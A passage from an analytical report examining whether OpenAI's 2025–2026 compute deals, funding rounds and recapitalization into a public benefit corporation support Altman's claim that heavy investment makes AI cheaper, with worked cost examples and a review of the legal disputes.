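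There is also little evidence that the largest builders offered the cheapest AI. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models made up most of the best-value options at low and middle prices, while closed models led only at the highest scores. In Du's comparison of 318 models in March 2026, the two best-value models came from Liquid, a small developer. These results may reflect OpenAI's pricing choices more than its costs, which are not public for individual models.

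Cheaper capital lowers the cost of computing only modestly, even though the sums invested are huge. If a chip and its share of the data centre cost $60,000, and the owner borrows that amount and repays it evenly over four years, the average debt is $30,000. Interest on that debt adds $0.34 to the chip's hourly cost at a 10% rate and $0.17 at 5%, so halving the rate would take about 6% off an hourly cost of $3. A company's own spending could raise or lower the rate, because long contracts with a reliable customer reassure lenders, while a customer that spends far more than it earns worries them.

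The cost formula leaves out margins, which a seller can cut to lower its price even when its costs stay the same. Competition increased in 2024. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* reported that DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens, after cutting the price of one model by 46%. Du finds a statistical break in the price trend in May 2024, when GPT-4o and a new DeepSeek model appeared, although the test uses only 60 hand-collected prices. Early in 2025, DeepSeek offered a reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power. DeepSeek's lower price doesn't prove this, because its model may have been cheaper to run, but it did give buyers an alternative.

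OpenAI's accounts suggest that thinner margins explain only a small part of its price cuts. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's gross margin was about 40% in 2024 and about 30% from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. The company therefore took in about $1.67 for every dollar it spent on running its models in 2024, and about $1.43 in late 2025, or 14% less. Margins on particular customers could have changed by more than these averages, especially since roughly half of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 went on free ChatGPT users. But even if OpenAI had given up its whole margin in 2024 and charged only what its models cost to run, its prices would have fallen by 40%, with no margin left for further cuts.

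Heavy investment can make AI cheaper if several companies build too much capacity and cut prices to keep their chips busy. Their margins would shrink, and their investors would bear the loss. While chips are scarce, however, heavy investment could have the opposite effect. A company that secures most of the available supply leaves its rivals with less to sell, so it faces less competitive pressure to pass its savings on to users.

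### Why heavy buying can raise costs first

Over a year or two, the supply of advanced chips is nearly fixed. A new chip factory takes years to build, and one company, TSMC, makes nearly every leading AI chip, according to UNU. When buyers want more than the factories can produce, the chips go to whoever pays most. The same applies to the specialised memory that AI chips need, to electrical equipment and to grid connections.

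In the invented example, if competition among buyers raised the hourly cost of a chip from $3 to $4.50, a million tokens would cost $1.25 instead of $0.83. A company would need 50% more output from each chip to bring the cost back to $0.83. Other buyers of the same parts, including those outside AI, would also pay more.

High prices also encourage suppliers to expand, which may eventually make costs lower than they would have been without the rush. So Altman could be right about the long run even if he is wrong about the next two years. That depends on whether suppliers believe the demand will last, because a factory that takes three years to build is a poor investment if orders stop after two. Firm, long-term purchase commitments from AI companies give suppliers much more confidence than announcements that the buyer can cancel.

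From 2023 to 2025, software improved fast enough to outweigh any such pressure, so it is difficult to tell from token prices alone whether the buildout was raising or lowering costs. Because software was getting three times better every year, the cost of a token would have halved in a year even if chip costs had risen 50%.

### The frontier got more expensive

The best available AI became more expensive even as the price of a given level of capability fell. In March 2025 OpenAI began selling access to o1-pro at $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens. Willison (2025) noted that this was ten times the price of o1 and a thousand times the price of GPT-4o mini. GPT-4, the best model two years earlier, had cost $30 and $60 for the same amounts.

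Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even as the price of inference falls. If a unit of inference becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much inference, the best answer costs ten times as much as before. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

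Altman's essay implies something similar. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each equal improvement might need, say, ten times as much compute. If costs fell tenfold every year, someone with a fixed budget could get one such improvement a year, and anyone who wanted two would have to spend ten times more. On these assumptions, people with ordinary budgets keep getting better AI every year, but people with very large budgets can stay ahead of them indefinitely.

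Many consumers could still use the best models in 2025, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that access could become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets. They found that about half of the measured progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending per test. The share was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering, so a low budget was less of a handicap there.

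Du's figures appear to show the same split, with prices halving every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and no steady decline for flagship models. But Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A top model whose price drops below $5 no longer counts as one, so the method would hide much of any decline.

The evidence conflicts on whether the cost of completing a whole task, the measure Friar prefers, has fallen. Tokens got cheaper, but reasoning models used many more of them. Zhu found no reliable fall in the price per completed task after adjusting for quality, but that result is weak because it relies on token counts from a single date in mid-2026 and covers few of the cheapest models. Zhu also cites a 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman, who estimate that the cost of completing a task had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 if the user picked the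 cheapest model and settings. Both findings could be true, since a careful engineer who chose a model for each task may have saved a lot of money while an office that always used the newest reasoning model may have saved nothing.

### Cheaper use, higher spending

Falling prices did not reduce overall spending on AI. Economists call this a rebound effect, in which people respond to a lower price by using more, offsetting some or all of the saving. When the extra use more than offsets the saving, spending rises, which is the Jevons paradox that Friar invoked.

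Whether total spending rises or falls when the price drops depends on how much use increases. Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so if the price falls by 90% and people use five times as much, spending halves. If they use twelve times as much, it rises by 20%. If use is proportional to the price raised to the power −*e*, where *e* is the price elasticity, spending is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 − *e*. Spending therefore rises as the price falls whenever *e* is greater than one.

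*Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that the elasticity is above one, meaning that each tenfold cut in cost expands the market more than tenfold, so total energy use rises even though each token takes less. Its evidence is mostly that inference grew from about a third of AI's electricity use in 2023 to 60–70% in 2024. OpenAI's spending also supports this argument. Figures collected by Sevilla and colleagues imply that the company spent about $2.4 billion running its models in 2024 and $8.8 billion in 2025, while the cost of a fixed level of AI was falling at least fivefold a year by the MIT estimates.

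That is consistent with a strong rebound but doesn't prove one. Spending also rose because models got better, more people heard about ChatGPT, and OpenAI gave so much of it away. None of these studies measured how much more people used AI when only the price changed, which is the evidence needed to support Altman's claim that "lower prices lead to much more use."

In a strong rebound, cheaper AI leads to more investment. The universal prosperity principle also depends on investment making AI cheaper, but the price record through the end of 2025 supports this second claim much less than the first.

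## January 2025 to April 2026: the infrastructure commitments

Over about 15 months, OpenAI announced most of the purchases that Altman would later say "look weird". It usually gave its reasons at the time, so we can check how often they included lower cost and wide access.

### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate, a new company to build AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate intended to invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion "immediately". The cloud company Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX also invested. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations.

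The partners promised to secure American leadership in AI, create hundreds of thousands of American jobs, help re-industrialise the country and protect its national security. They also expected "massive economic benefit for the entire world", but did not explain how that benefit would reach the world. They did not mention the cost of computing or the price of AI. Altman presented the plan alongside President Trump and called it the "most important project of this era", as Goldman (2025) reported. He had argued for cheap, abundant compute in "The Intelligence Age" four months earlier, but chose other arguments for this audience.

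The announcement gave a sum of money but no amount of computing capacity. If the $500 billion is to pay for the ten gigawatts OpenAI is targeting by 2029, each gigawatt would cost about $50 billion.

OpenAI also planned data centres abroad through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. One was Stargate UAE, a giant site planned with the Emirati company G42, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips*. Foreign sites have a limited effect on access, because someone in Abu Dhabi can already use a chatbot that runs in Texas. But they can shorten delays, keep data in the country and give the host government more control.

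### A gigawatt a week

Altman returned to the idea of cheap AI in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that once researchers had made superintelligence safe, the next step might be to make it "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated". He also described how building could lower costs, which he had not done in his earlier essays. Robots would build more robots and data centres, and as this work became automated, the cost of intelligence would fall to nearly the cost of electricity.

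That would be very cheap. Altman said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would pay for the electricity behind about 29,000 queries. But the saving depends on robots that did not yet exist, so it is no reason to think that buying a lot of chips from existing factories would make each chip cheaper.

In September 2025, Altman published "Abundant Intelligence", which described his goal of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. At that pace, OpenAI could build Stargate's ten gigawatts in ten weeks. He expected that reaching it would take years and require innovation in chips, power, construction and robotics.

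Altman's main reason for building more infrastructure was demand for compute, both to run models and to train better ones. He suggested that ten gigawatts might let AI either find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on Earth, and that without enough compute people would have to choose between the two. He wanted to build in the United States because other countries were adding chip factories and power plants much faster. He also wrote that "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue".

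Altman emphasized access to AI in the essay and wondered if people might eventually consider it "a fundamental human right", but he didn't discuss price. He used "abundant" to mean that there would be a lot of AI, not that a poor family or school could afford it. A company that sells its compute on the open market sells to whoever pays, regardless of whether cancer research or tutoring is more important. Tutoring for every student would need either very low prices or somebody to cover the bill.

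The same month, OpenAI (2025) made a more geopolitical case to policymakers in an infrastructure paper, noting that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction and the United States had none.

### The supplier deals

OpenAI had already agreed to buy $300 billion of cloud computing from Oracle. On 22 September 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Nvidia announced a letter of intent to deploy at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt was deployed. Altman said the capacity would produce new AI breakthroughs and make them available to people and businesses "at scale", and Brockman talked about bringing the benefits to everyone.

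On 6 October, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement for six gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival. Altman said AMD's chips would help "bring the benefits of advanced AI to everyone faster". On 13 October, OpenAI announced a plan with Broadcom for ten gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design itself.

In late October, OpenAI committed to $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services at the time of the recapitalization, a change that made it easier for OpenAI to raise money. In November it committed to $38 billion from Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships* (2026).

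In Stratechery's October 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said it was "brutally difficult" to have enough infrastructure to serve demand, and called the buildout a "company scale bet". The interviewer put the deals at about a trillion dollars and asked who would pay. Altman answered, "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it", and said OpenAI would help its partners with financing in the meantime.

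### How AMD helped pay its customer

AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US financial regulator, sets out the terms. OpenAI could buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, about a tenth of the company according to The Decoder. It would earn the right in stages:

1. OpenAI, or a partner such as a cloud company, buys AMD's chips. The first block of shares vests (becomes available) after AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and the full 160 million require purchases of six gigawatts.
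2. AMD's share price also has to reach certain targets, rising to $600 for the last block, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial conditions.
3. OpenAI pays a cent per share and owns stock that it can keep or sell, for example to buy more chips.

The whole block would cost OpenAI $1.6 million. At $600 a share it would be worth $96 billion.

The warrant works like a rebate in shares. AMD gets a large customer, and its existing shareholders bear the cost because they each own a smaller share of the company. This can make compute much cheaper for OpenAI, but it does not reduce the silicon, electricity or labour that goes into a chip. A rebate helps the prosperity argument only if OpenAI passes the savings on to its users, whereas a better manufacturing process could lower costs for every buyer.

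US senator Elizabeth Warren criticised OpenAI's "circular spending arrangements" in a January 2026 letter to Altman. In the clearest example, the proposed Nvidia deal, Nvidia would invest in OpenAI and OpenAI would buy Nvidia's systems. Those sales would be weaker evidence of demand, because Nvidia would have supplied some of the money. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both a customer and much of its investment. Warren (2026) worried that such links could spread losses through the wider economy.

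Stratechery's interviewer remarked that a deal with OpenAI could raise a partner's market value by 20% or more. Altman called this "a little silly" and did not expect it to last. In AMD's case, it created another loop, because such a rise would bring OpenAI closer to the share-price targets in its own warrant.

A circular deal can still be a good one. OpenAI would receive chips it could use to earn money, and AMD hands over shares only after it has sold a lot of hardware. The deal's success ultimately depends on whether customers outside the deal pay enough for AI to cover the cost of providing it.

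### Designing its own chip

The Broadcom deal is the clearest case of the vertical integration that Altman defended in April 2026. AI companies mostly run their models on graphics processors (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD design for many customers. OpenAI planned to replace some of these with a chip designed around its own models. Broadcom would help develop the chip and supply the networking equipment that connects thousands of them. IEEE ComSoc lists an earlier report that OpenAI would make an "inference AI" chip with Broadcom and the manufacturer TSMC, which suggests that OpenAI wanted the chip mainly for answering users' requests.

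Custom chips could lower the cost of a token. OpenAI would no longer pay Nvidia's profit margin on those chips, though Broadcom would charge its own. The designers could leave out circuits that OpenAI's models don't need and balance the chip's memory and arithmetic to suit them. Smaller chips are also usually cheaper, because more of them fit on each disc of silicon. Brockman said that OpenAI had used its own AI in the design and achieved "massive area reductions", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025).

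In the earlier example, a chip that costs $3 an hour produces a million tokens for $0.83. If a custom chip cost $2 an hour and produced 20% more tokens in the same time, a million tokens would cost $0.46.

Buying custom chips on a huge scale can make each one cheaper. For illustration, if a chip costs $1 billion to design, the design adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip when a company makes 100,000 of them, but only $500 when it makes two million. The risk is that designing a chip takes years, and by the time it is ready researchers may have moved to models that run better on other hardware. OpenAI would also have to compete for TSMC's limited capacity, as Nvidia and AMD do. When Stratechery raised that bottleneck, Altman replied, "I would like TSMC to just build more capacity."

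When it announced its chip deal with Broadcom, OpenAI (2025) said that designing its own chips would let it build what it had learned from its models into the hardware, "unlocking new levels of capability and intelligence". It did not argue that the deal would make AI cheaper. Only a Broadcom executive, Charlie Kawwas, mentioned cost, describing the combined equipment as "cost and performance optimized".

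### What the $1.4 trillion included

On 6 November 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years", as ITPro reported. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the $20 billion in annualized revenue he expected OpenAI to reach by the end of 2025.

The deals behind such totals were not equally firm:

- **Cloud purchases.** OpenAI committed to buy from Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and AWS ($38 billion), a total of $588 billion.
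- **AMD.** OpenAI and AMD announced a "definitive agreement" for six gigawatts, but AMD's filing describes a binding commitment to buy only the first.
- **Broadcom.** The companies had signed a term sheet, an outline of the main terms that usually comes before a full contract.
- **Nvidia.** The companies had signed a letter of intent and still had to finalise the details.
- **Stargate.** The $500 billion was an intention to invest, and much of the money would come from partners.

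Published totals differ partly because people count different items from this list. Warren, for example, wrote that OpenAI had "agreed to purchase" ten gigawatts from Nvidia, although the companies had announced only a letter of intent. Some totals may also count the same capacity twice, since OpenAI could rent a data centre from Oracle that contains Nvidia chips and belongs to Stargate.

The Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom plans add up to 26 gigawatts, which would cost $1.3 trillion at Stargate's implied price of $50 billion per gigawatt. This is close to Altman's figure of $1.4 trillion, though he may have calculated it differently. The three cloud commitments alone add up to less than half as much.

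Warren estimated that OpenAI's commitments exceeded its projected revenue by up to $300 billion. She added up projected revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, for a total of $1.1 trillion. This leaves out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027, which would narrow the gap. But the estimate also counts all revenue as available for infrastructure, with nothing set aside for salaries or other costs, so OpenAI could need much more outside money than it suggests.

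Other companies had already taken on some of the risk. Warren cited a report that partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for OpenAI.

### The backstop dispute

The day before Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure, Friar suggested in a public interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop", or guarantee, for the financing of AI chips. She replied "Exactly" when the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

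Taxpayers would repay a guaranteed loan if OpenAI or a partner could not, so lenders would accept a lower interest rate. In the earlier example, halving the interest rate cut a chip's hourly cost by only about 6%, so a guarantee would do more to help companies borrow huge sums than to lower the cost of each token.

Friar withdrew the remark that night, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. She wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

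Altman then wrote in a long post on X, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He added that other companies would keep serving customers if OpenAI failed. He did support loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he saw as national industrial policy, and he thought governments might build and own computing capacity themselves.

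Warren was not satisfied. She pointed out that Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but had not rejected support for the industry, and that OpenAI would benefit from such support. On 27 October, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI servers and data centres, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers of equipment such as grid components.

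Companies get a tax credit whether or not they succeed, so it isn't a bailout. But it could lower the cost of building far more than a guarantee would. If all of a $10 billion data centre qualified, the owner would get $3.5 billion back. Taxpayers would cover that amount, making AI infrastructure cheaper for OpenAI and its partners.

Altman also said OpenAI was building so early because large projects take years and it was already limiting customers' use of its products and delaying new features. He thought the risk of having too little compute was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much". CIOL (2025) summarised the end of his post as a hope for "abundant, cheap AI that benefits society", but most of his argument was about demand.

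### The lower figure and the funding round

In February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). That is less than half of the earlier $1.4 trillion, but the earlier figure covered eight years, to about 2033. Spending $600 billion from 2026 to 2030 would average $120 billion a year, and OpenAI could still reach the old total by spending about $270 billion in each of the following three years. That increase would be very steep, so OpenAI has probably scaled back its plans at least somewhat.

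OpenAI also forecast more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030. Revenue was running at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow by roughly 70% a year for five years to meet that forecast.

On 27 February OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), it said its aims were meeting demand and "providing everyone access to our products". The round closed on 31 March at $122 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion.

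Amazon and Nvidia, two of the three largest investors, were also suppliers. OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of AWS services over eight years, including two gigawatts of computing on Amazon's own Trainium chips. Amazon made $35 billion of its $50 billion investment conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Nvidia invested $30 billion, less than a third of the maximum in its September letter. The round came with five gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, half of the original ten, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI Raises $110B, Locks in 5 GW of NVIDIA AI Capacity* (2026).

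Lower cost became a prominent part of OpenAI's case in March. Fortune (2026) reported on the 12th that Altman called making AI "too cheap to meter" the ultimate goal of the buildout. "We want to flood the world with intelligence," he said. In its funding announcement at the end of the month, OpenAI also argued that access to compute lowers the cost of delivering AI at scale. Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the money would help OpenAI "deliver intelligence more efficiently" (Estrada, 2026).

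### Friar's reported doubts

On 27 April, the day after Altman published the five principles, the Wall Street Journal reported that Friar had told colleagues OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if its revenue did not grow fast enough. The company had missed several monthly revenue targets. It had also aimed for one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 but still had only about 900 million in February.

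Friar and other executives wanted more spending discipline, which sometimes put them at odds with Altman, according to the Journal article that Low (2026) reposted. The Decoder added that OpenAI's board had questioned Altman's strategy of securing ever more compute. It put the spending he had committed to in the 2025 deals at roughly $600 billion, close to the total of the three cloud commitments.

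Altman and Friar responded that night. "This is ridiculous," they said in a statement quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. "We are totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can." In the statement, they denied that they disagreed or were pulling back, but did not address whether OpenAI had missed its targets. A finance chief can support buying as much compute as possible and still warn that the company may not be able to afford it, so the denial and the report of her warning could both be accurate.

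Shares in Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave fell the next day. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, thought investors had overreacted, since demand for OpenAI's products remained strong.

### Ten gigawatts and the flywheel

On 29 April, OpenAI announced that it had passed its target of securing ten gigawatts of capacity in the United States more than two years early, having added over three gigawatts in the previous 90 days. Securing capacity can mean signing for data centres that do not exist yet, and OpenAI didn't report how much was already running.

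By then it was giving almost every reason it had used since Stargate began, including lower cost.

| Date | Step or statement | Main reasons OpenAI or Altman gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate, $500 billion | US leadership, jobs, national security, benefit to the world |
| June 2025 | "The Gentle Singularity" | Scientific progress, **lower cost**, wide access |
| September 2025 | Nvidia, 10 gigawatts | Better models, wide access |
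| September 2025 | "Abundant Intelligence" | Demand, better models, building in the US, revenue, wide access |
| October 2025 | AMD, 6 gigawatts | Faster progress, wide access |
| October 2025 | Broadcom, 10 gigawatts | Better models, demand, benefit to humanity |
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion total | Demand, long construction times; **lower cost** in CIOL's summary |
| February 2026 | $110 billion of funding | Demand, wide access |
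| March 2026 | Altman's remarks and the $122 billion round | **Lower cost**, wide access, strategic advantage |
| April 2026 | 10 gigawatts passed | Demand, better models, **lower cost**, wide access, national influence |

Wide access was a regular theme from the middle of 2025. Altman's June essay, written before the big chip deals, mentions lower cost, but OpenAI did not give it as a reason when it announced them. This omission is only weak evidence about its motives, because a chip supplier is unlikely to want its name on a press release about cheaper computing. That explanation is less convincing for "Abundant Intelligence", which Altman wrote for his own blog in the middle of the deals and which also left out cost. He clearly held the belief about lower cost before OpenAI made most of these purchases, but demand and better models are the more likely reasons for them.

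The April post also gives OpenAI's fullest description of its "flywheel", in which revenue from better models pays for more compute. Altman had used the word for a similar loop in June 2025.

OpenAI's revenue did not yet cover its spending. For 2026, the company was aiming for $30 billion of revenue and expected to spend about $25 billion more than it took in, according to The Decoder. That implies spending of roughly $55 billion, nearly half of which would have to come from investors, lenders or savings. Fast-growing companies often operate this way, but it makes the flywheel depend on people continuing to fund it. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve".

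Lower costs would help the flywheel because OpenAI would keep more of each dollar of revenue. But OpenAI can't both reinvest a saving in data centres and pass it on to customers as a lower price, unless the lower price attracts enough extra paid use to make up for the cut.

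## October 2025: the recapitalization and the dispute over it

By the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had agreed to buy far more compute than its revenue could pay for, so it needed investors to cover the gap. On 28 October it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, in which every investor now owns ordinary shares with no cap on profits. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

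The directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the business affects. OpenAI Group's stated benefit is the mission of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

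### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the 2019 capped-profit structure, the nonprofit was entitled to everything left after investors and staff reached the caps on their returns. It now gets the same fraction of the company's value whether OpenAI does fairly well or extraordinarily well.

Suppose that investors and staff could have collected up to $1 trillion in total under the old caps. If the business eventually had $1 trillion to distribute, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure, while a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. At $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old structure, compared with $1.3 trillion from the stake. It would receive the same amount under either arrangement at about $1.35 trillion.

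So the nonprofit gave up much of the money it would have received if OpenAI became enormously successful, in return for money it is far more likely to receive. That is a sensible trade for a charity that wants to fund medical research this decade. It looks worse under the universal prosperity principle, because Altman's argument is about a future in which AI creates extraordinary wealth. In that future, the old structure would have sent most of the money to an organisation with a duty to everyone.

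The Foundation also has a warrant that restores some of this claim. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation will receive additional shares, and more of them the further the price has risen. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but doesn't say how many shares, so outsiders can't work out how much of the old claim the warrant replaces.

The old claim may have been weaker than it sounds. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* cites a 2023 report that OpenAI had arranged for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025, although it had originally expected caps to fall. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 200 times after four years and 600 times after ten.

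### Why investors wanted ordinary shares

A cap takes away only the best outcomes, but investors in a risky company are paying largely for those outcomes. Imagine someone who is deciding whether to put $1 billion into an AI company, with invented odds:

| Outcome | Chance | Ordinary shares pay | Shares capped at 10 times pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Moderate success | 45% | $3 billion | $3 billion |
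| Enormous success | 5% | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| Average, weighted by chance | | $3.35 billion | $1.85 billion |

The cap matters in only one case in 20, yet it removes almost half of the average return. An investor who wants to double their money on average, to make up for the risk and the wait, would buy the ordinary shares and refuse the capped ones. To raise the same money with capped shares, the company would have to offer a stake about twice as large, so that a moderate success paid $6.3 billion instead of $3 billion.

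OpenAI said well before the recapitalization that it needed a new structure to raise money. In a December 2024 post, it wrote that investors wanted to back it but, with so much capital at stake, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the old structure did not let its board directly consider "the interests of those who would finance the mission". OpenAI gave this plainer justification 16 months before the 2026 principles, which some readers took as a justification for the recapitalization. The company did not argue in that post or in Taylor's announcement of the finished deal that ordinary shares would make AI cheaper.

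There is good evidence that investors cared. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that SoftBank approved $22.5 billion for OpenAI on condition that it completed the restructuring. But OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion under the old structure in 2024, which Fortune (2024) called the largest venture capital round in history. The cap might well still have stopped OpenAI from raising the $122 billion it collected in early 2026. At Stargate's implied price of $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about two and a half gigawatts.

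OpenAI's choice of legal form is harder to explain as a necessity. Engadget points out that Delaware had already allowed public benefit corporations for nearly six years when OpenAI created the capped structure in 2019. The differences by 2025 were how much money OpenAI wanted and how much bargaining power its investors had.

### Microsoft's price

Microsoft also had to agree, and the negotiations took nearly a year. Fortune (2025) described them as OpenAI's main obstacle to completing the deal. Under the agreement, Microsoft held a stake worth around $135 billion and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that an independent panel verifies as AGI. OpenAI also committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

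In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and the agreement lifted restrictions on how OpenAI could raise capital, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI signed its cloud deal with Amazon the following month. The recapitalization could have made compute cheaper by letting OpenAI choose between clouds, since a customer with a choice should be able to get a better price. But OpenAI had less to bargain with after promising Microsoft so much. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in late April 2026, at about the time Altman published the principles.

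### What Delaware and California required

OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity.

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that part in 2025 after pressure from both offices, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, then decided not to object to the revised plan. Her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, reached the same decision in an agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main conditions were:

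- The Foundation keeps the sole right to appoint the company's directors, through a special class of shares. Its board can give up those shares, but it must tell California at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
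- The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and staff without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The directors must set aside shareholders' interests only on questions of safety and security. They can weigh profit in the usual way when they decide how much to charge for ChatGPT, or whether to spend a saving on lower prices or on another data centre. The conditions also set no minimum for the Foundation's spending. The Foundation's free access to OpenAI's models comes closest to the principle's aim of giving people powerful AI, since the Foundation could use it to help charities or researchers who can't pay. But OpenAI has to provide that access only where the Foundation reasonably needs it for its mission.

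### The case against the change

Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees, nonprofit leaders and academics, asked the attorneys general to intervene in April 2025, while OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. The campaign's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI had a legally enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors, and that its own Charter placed competitive and financial goals below its charitable purpose. On this view, investors' dislike of the old structure was no reason to change it, because OpenAI had designed that structure to limit what investors could demand.

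OpenAI replied that it could not pursue the mission without their money. This is a serious answer if the mission requires OpenAI to build AGI, but the Charter also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build it. So a smaller OpenAI that raised less money could still have served the mission, though with less influence over how AGI turned out.

The campaign won its main demand when OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. In a November 2025 update, Not For Private Gain wrote that how OpenAI used its new structure could matter more than the legal outcome, and proposed five signs to watch for over the following year. Taylor credited the attorneys general with improving the plan and called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

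Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. That episode suggests the board's legal power was real but very hard to use.

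When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but it agreed that one of those seven would leave the company's board within a year. California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their duties to each. The overlap probably helps the boards work together more smoothly. But if high prices served the company and low prices served the mission, mostly the same people would represent both interests.

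### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk wanted a court to undo the change altogether. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, a little over a quarter of the cash it raised from donors. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He asked the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft hand over up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, as Ruwitch (2026) reported. That is more than the Foundation's stake was worth at closing. But without the for-profit company, OpenAI would have had no obvious way to pay for the compute it had ordered.

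Jury selection began on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published the principles. In Semafor's summary, Musk claimed that Altman "stole a charity", and OpenAI called the claim "sour grapes" over ChatGPT's success.

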